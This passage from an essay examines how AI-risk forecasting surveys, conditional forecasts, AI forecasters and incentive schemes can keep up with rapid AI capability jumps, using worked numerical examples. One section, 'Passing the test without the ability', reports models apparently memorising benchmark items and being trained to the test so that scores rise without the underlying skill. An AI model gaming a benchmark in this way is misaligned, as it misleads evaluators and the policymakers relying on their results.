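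In the tracking model, this can happen even when every forecaster gets some news. Suppose the right answer rises by 10 points and 100 forecasters each get a different noisy signal of the rise. Because each signal is unreliable, forecasters should move 40% of the way towards their own, but they overreact and move 60%. A forecaster whose signal indicates a rise of 20 points therefore goes up by 12 when only 8 were justified, and will on average have to come back down. Across all 100 forecasters, however, the noise nearly cancels, so the average signal is close to the true 10 points. Someone who could see all the signals would move almost the full 10, while the average forecast moves only 6.

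If individuals overreact by 50%, the average moves too little when the right individual response is below two thirds of the signal, and too much when it is above. The average also overshoots if everyone sees the *same* noisy signal, because the noise doesn't cancel. In that case the average should move by 40% of the signal, as each individual should, but it moves by 60%.

AI forecasters get shared signals, such as a company's announcement of a benchmark record, and also learn from using models in their own work, which is closer to a set of separate signals. Extending the crowd's latest revision, as AlexMennen's formula does, should help when the signals are separate and hurt when they are shared. An organiser can get some idea of which kind forecasters are responding to by looking at their individual revisions. If the revisions differ widely in size and direction, the forecasters probably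 know different things, and the organiser should move the average further than they did. If nearly everyone moved by a similar amount in the same week, they were probably all reacting to one announcement, and the organiser should leave the average as it is.

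## How can surveys and questions be designed to keep up with events?

A weighting rule can't help much if hardly anyone has entered a forecast since a capability jump. The organiser then needs new forecasts, or old ones that already allow for what has happened. In the earlier example of a delayed survey, 316 days passed between an evaluator's measurement and a government department's use of an estimate that reflected it. Better survey design can remove most of that delay, but it does little to shorten the time before the measurement, which depends mainly on what companies disclose and when.

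### Forecasts made before the event

A conditional forecast estimates how high a risk would be if AI reached some capability, so readers can switch to that figure the day an evaluator finds that AI has reached it. The 2025 study of biological risk collected such forecasts for thirteen scenarios.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute piloted the approach with 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. According to METR, participants estimated the chance that AI progress would become about three times as fast, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. Participants then answered again, assuming that AI had reached various milestones.

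| Assumption | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |

If AI passes such a test, a reader who trusts the superforecasters can immediately replace 8% with 18%. Assuming that AI would pass also closed most of the gap between the groups.

Participants thought they would learn much less from RE-Bench, whose machine-learning tasks take a person about a day. Many already expected AI to beat people on it by 2027, and an event that people expect can't raise their forecasts much when it happens. If E is the speed-up and C is passing the test, then

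P(E given C) ≤ P(E) ÷ P(C).

Someone who gives E an 8% chance and C a 90% chance can raise their forecast for E to at most 8.9% if AI passes. If they had given C a 25% chance, they could raise it to 32%. Organisers should therefore choose conditions that panellists consider uncertain. They should also publish the forecast for the case where the condition is not met. With C at 90%, for example, someone who would move from 8% to 8.5% after a pass should drop to 3.5% if AI fails.

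The two groups disagreed far more about consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling of the world's energy use in a single year. For each event, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold or tenfold speed-up, but the gap remained. Pooling the forecasts would hide this gap, so organisers should publish each group's conditional forecasts separately. The medians are also fragile, because there were only 18 participants and some of them differed by several orders of magnitude.

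Conditional forecasts take a lot of panellists' time. Three yes-or-no conditions produce 8 combinations and five produce 32, so a survey has room for only a few conditions. The answers also go out of date, because panellists imagining a future model will probably assume today's safeguards. An expiry date of six months or a year would discourage readers from relying on old answers after circumstances have changed.

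Sarma and colleagues would make questions conditional on things governments control, such as investment or diplomacy. A minister who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether a particular policy would change that chance.

### Passing the test without the ability

Conditional forecasts mislead if AI meets the condition without gaining the ability panellists had in mind. One participant in METR's pilot expected some training to the test on RE-Bench, perhaps unintentional, because its small set of tasks is fixed. Such training can raise scores without much improving the ability to do research. Another participant doubted that RE-Bench captured the novelty and open-ended planning that real research needs.

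*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence of this gap. Some models had apparently memorised parts of the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, since up to 35% of their output matched it word for word, compared with 18% on similar tasks elsewhere. Reasoning models' scores fell by as much as 65% on one test when researchers rephrased the questions. In another study, AI-written code ran at least three times slower than code written by people. Mathematics benchmarks mostly contain problems with clear answers, while working mathematicians often have incomplete information and several reasonable approaches. Newer models may do better on all of these, but evaluators still have to check whether they do.

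Suppose an ability would raise a risk from 2% to 10%, and panellists think an AI system that passes a test for it has a 60% chance of having the ability. After a pass, the estimate should be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%. An organiser who publishes 10% has overreacted, even though the panel answered the question about the ability correctly.

Evaluators can make the test a better guide by keeping its questions secret, replacing them every month or generating them as the test runs. Sarma and colleagues recommend all three. Evidence from real work is an even better guide, but it takes longer to collect. A sensible compromise is to publish a provisional estimate after the test and revise it when that evidence arrives.

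### Surveys that respond to events

Running an extra survey after a capability jump avoids the wait for the next scheduled one, which averages six months if the survey is annual. Sarma and colleagues want governments to decide in advance which events would make them reconsider. They suggest AI completing multi-week software projects on its own and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. An evaluator can test for the first fairly directly. Testing for the second requires deciding whether the 50% refers to tasks, hours or spending, and getting data that only AI companies have. Sarma and colleagues would like companies to measure it in a standard way, but expect each to be reluctant to go first because of competitors and possible regulation.

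The *International AI Safety Report*, which involves more than 100 experts, is the best example of a large project that published between scheduled editions. After the first edition in January 2025, its organisers released "Key Updates" on 15 October and 25 November (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). The next full edition followed on 3 February 2026 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

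The organisers said they published both updates because AI was changing too quickly for one report a year. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) describe what had changed by October in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Reasoning models had gone from a recent development with uncertain implications to tools that millions of people used daily. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all added safeguards to new models because of concerns about biological and other weapons. The November update covered technical safeguards and risk management.

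These updates came about nine and ten months after the first edition, so they weren't a fast response to any one event. They also went out of date quickly. The October update put the best models at over 60% on SWE-bench Verified, and the record was 80.9% by the end of the year. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a page last revised on 1 June 2026, still refers to only two updates. Apparently Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced nine weeks after the second edition, had not prompted a third by then. The organisers may have had good reasons to wait, but a trigger set in advance would have required them to decide whether to publish another update.

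Triggers can also go off by mistake. METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, so a trigger of "a time horizon above 10 hours" could fire, or fail to fire, by chance. If each of the sixteen major release dates in 2025 had a 5% chance of a false alarm, an organiser could expect 0.8 false alarms a year. Requiring two independent tests to agree would reduce this to 0.04, although two tests of the same model are never fully independent.

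An extra survey doesn't need the whole panel. Suppose the standard deviation is 15 points for people's estimates but 6 points for their revisions. If the organiser compares the averages of two different groups of 60 people, the standard error of the change is 2.7 points. Asking the same 60 people twice reduces it to 0.8. A random quarter of a 240-person panel can thus give a fast and fairly precise answer, and rotating the quarters spreads the work across the panel.

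Organisers should include good news among the triggers for extra surveys. If only alarming results prompt one, the estimate can rise between regular surveys but never fall.

### AI forecasters

AI systems can reread the news and answer every open question daily, which removes the delay before human forecasters notice an event and return to the question. Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters ("Pros") on the same questions. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bot team's average scores:

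| Season | Bots' score against Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the Pros typically gave the actual outcome about 61% where the bots gave it 50%. A score of −0.26 is a negligible difference, and the Pros' lead could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot.

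These comparisons are also slow to appear. Wilson published the spring results, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), on 2 September, more than four months after the tournament's last questions opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes several AI systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on a separate benchmark. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them, so the human baseline was stale. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

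Accuracy in these contests doesn't show that bots revise their forecasts well. The organisers' announcement, *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament* (2026), notes that the normal tournaments do not require updating, unlike a smaller contest called Market Pulse. Most tournament questions also resolve within months, so they can't show how bots would handle questions about AGI in the 2040s.

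Researchers could directly test how AI models revise their forecasts. *FutureEval* (2026) explains that Metaculus already runs major models on most of its open questions. If Metaculus asked the same model each question every week, it would soon have thousands of revisions for Nordhaus's test. It could also tell one copy of a model about a release and keep the news from another copy, which nobody can do reliably with people.

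**Shared errors.** If N forecasters each have a typical error of σ, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average has a typical error of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

If each bot's error has a standard deviation of 10 points and the errors are uncorrelated, going from 10 bots to 274 cuts the combined forecast's error from 3.2 points to 0.6. With a correlation of 0.6, it falls only from 8.0 to 7.8. Bots probably share many errors, because most of the best ones use models from the same few companies. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the top ten, scoring −12.08 against the Pros, presumably because many of the remaining bots were weak.

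Bots can also share instructions. Metaculus runs dozens of its own bots with one standard prompt, which includes the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for most questions, but after a capability jump it could make all the bots underreact at the same time.

**Copied forecasts.** *Not So Fast*, by the company Good Judgment, argues that an AI forecaster that anchors to market prices will move whenever the market does, even if the market is overreacting. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in how they compare with AI, but the problem is real and applies to slow markets too. A bot that copies an old Metaculus median every morning submits an old forecast under a new date. Organisers who want independent answers should hide the crowd's forecast from bots as well as people.

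Like SaferAI's language-model "experts", forecasting bots can rely on outdated training data. Web search helps, but the model still has to search for the right thing and rely on what it finds over what it learned in training. Organisers can put the latest results in the prompt and record each model's training cutoff beside its forecast.

### Scoring each piece of evidence

Most AI forecasters read all the evidence together and then give a probability. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different method, called "Likelihood Elicitation and Aggregation for Probabilistic forecasting", which is unrelated to the expert panel also named LEAP.

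The method starts from a prior forecast, taken from historical data where possible. A language model then reads each piece of evidence separately and judges how strongly it supports each possible outcome, without seeing the other evidence or giving a forecast. If several items come from the same source, the method keeps only one. A fixed formula then combines the judgements with the prior. In a simplified yes-or-no case:

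new odds = prior odds × strength of item 1 × strength of item 2 × …

Suppose the prior is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and three reports are 3, 2 and 1.5 times as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no. The new odds are 0.25 × 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 2.25, or a probability of 69%. If the second report only repeats the first, the method leaves it out and the probability is 53%. Anyone can remove an item and see how much the forecast changes. The method should help with the conservatism that Edwards described.

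Chen and colleagues compared the method with the usual approach on identical evidence. On the subset of tasks they studied most closely, the method reduced the Brier score from 0.269 to 0.206 and roughly halved the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. It processed about twice as much text, but when they gave the usual approach the same prior and a similar processing budget, its score improved only to 0.250. The method's advantage grew as the forecast period lengthened from 7 days to 60, though even 60 days is very short for questions about AI risk.

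One of the method's safeguards could cause slow updating. When a numerical forecast has a prior from historical data, the method discards any evidence more than four standard deviations from that prior, to catch mistakes such as confused units. But a capability jump can look like such a mistake. With a prior of 12.7% for the MATH benchmark and a standard deviation of 5 points, the method would have discarded Minerva's score of 50.3%. An organiser who uses the method for AI questions should have a person check outlying evidence before discarding it. Chen and colleagues also point out that the method can't make up for evidence that is outdated or that nobody collected.

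### Paying for timely revisions

Forecasters have little reason to revise promptly if their payment depends on their forecast at a single moment. If only their first answer counts, they don't need to return, and if only the last one counts, they can wait. Averaging the score over the whole time a question is open gives them a reason to keep their forecasts accurate throughout.

Forecasters still gain little from updating quickly on long questions. When the right probability is p, a forecast f has an expected Brier score of p(1−p) + (f−p)². Suppose news raises the right probability from 20% to 60%. A forecaster who stays at 20% adds 0.4² = 0.16 to their expected score for each day they wait. A 30-day delay worsens the average score by 0.013 on a one-year question and by 0.0004 on a thirty-year question. If the organiser gives a separate score for the 60 days after each trigger, the same delay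 worsens that score by 0.08.

A flat fee for each revision would reward pointless changes. Payment should depend on improvement:

expected reward = (old forecast − p)² − (new forecast − p)².

If 60% is the correct forecast, moving from 20% to 60% earns 0.16, moving from 20% to 40% earns 0.12, and moving from 60% to 20% loses 0.16. The "old forecast" should be the panel's earlier median, because people scored against their own earlier forecasts could raise their scores by starting with a bad forecast and then correcting it.

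These payments can't be made until the outcome is known, and forecasters won't wait until 2100 to be paid. For distant risks, an organiser can pay them a fixed fee to review the question after each trigger, whether or not they change their number, and ask for a sentence of explanation. The fee encourages them to revisit the question, but it can't guarantee careful thought. Scored short-term questions in the same survey can at least show which panellists keep up with AI.

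### Baselines, crowds and dates

The organiser should check every displayed baseline on the day a survey opens, and show its date and measurement rules. AI Digest's revenue question showed how much it can matter when a baseline is a few months old. New results can also appear while a survey is open. METR published its figure for Mythos Preview three days before LEAP's eighth wave closed, so early and late respondents had different information. Recording when each person answered lets analysts separate the two groups.

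Hiding other people's forecasts from each participant until they have answered should make the average more accurate, as it did at Estimize. The benefit shrinks when participants return, because by then they have seen the crowd's answer. An organiser can reduce this problem by withholding the crowd's answer until the round closes.

Every published estimate should also carry an "information as of" date. Adding one takes almost no effort and shows readers how old the estimate is, though it doesn't make the estimate any newer. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, is a good model. It gives 11 August as the date of its Metaculus forecasts and 19 August as the date of its check on which questions had resolved. In the same style, AI Impacts' result would become "2047, from answers given in October 2023".

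### A specification for one risk estimate

These designs could work together on the question of whether a cyberattack carried out mostly by AI will cause at least $10 billion of damage before 2030. All the numbers in this example are invented. A panel of 240 people answers every quarter, beginning on 1 June 2027, and the organiser publishes the results two weeks later.

| Indicator | Trigger |
|---|---|
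| Attack ability | In two separate trials, an AI system takes over at least half of an evaluator's secret test networks without help |
| Defence | Large companies' median time to install urgent security updates falls below three days |
| Real harm | One attack carried out mostly by AI causes at least $500 million of damage |
| Anything else | A fifth of the panel asks for a new survey, or the AI forecasters' median changes by half within a week |

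The last trigger covers events that nobody thought to list. For the first two, panellists also give conditional forecasts in June:

| By the end of 2027 | Defence trigger not met | Defence trigger met |
|---|---|---|
| Attack trigger not met | 6% | 4% |
| Attack trigger met | 20% | 12% |

The panel gives the attack trigger a 40% chance and the defence trigger a 30% chance, and the two are treated as independent for simplicity. If AI meets the attack trigger, the risk is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 12% = 17.6%. If it doesn't, the risk is 5.4%. The overall estimate should therefore be 0.4 × 17.6% + 0.6 × 5.4%, or about 10.3%. A panellist whose overall answer is far from the figure implied by their conditional answers sees a prompt on the survey form to reconsider.

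The published estimate weights the panel at 70% and a group of AI forecasters at 30%. AI forecasters now match professionals on short-term questions, but nobody has tested them on rare events several years away. The organiser reviews the weights on a fixed date each year so that nobody can adjust them to soften an unwelcome result.

| Published | Reason | Panel | AI forecasters | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
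| 15 June 2027 | Regular survey | 10.3% | 8% | 9.6% |
| 14 July | Evaluator confirms the attack trigger | 17.6% | 14% | 16.5% (provisional) |
| 28 July | 60 panellists answer again | 13% | 14% | 13.3% |
| 15 September | Regular survey | 14% | 13% | 13.7% |

On 14 July the organiser uses the panel's conditional forecast from June and reruns the AI forecasters, so the estimate changes the same day. Two weeks later, 60 randomly chosen panellists have learned from the evaluator's report that the test networks had weaker monitoring than most large companies do, and they give a lower figure than the panel did in June. The organiser checks these panellists' June answers to make sure they weren't already unusually optimistic.

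If AI hadn't met the attack trigger by the end of December, the panel's part of the estimate would have fallen to 5.4% without another survey.

At an hour per person, the regular surveys take 960 hours of panellists' time a year. An extra half-hour survey of 60 people takes 30 hours, so three would add about 9%. Surveying the whole panel every month would take 2,880 hours a year and could still leave readers waiting several weeks after a jump.

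The July figure would appear as "13.3% by 2030; information as of 27 July 2027; next regular survey 1 September". Conditional forecasts would expire after six months unless panellists renewed them. If the organiser missed two regular surveys in a row, the website would mark the estimate as out of date and include the warning in any download.
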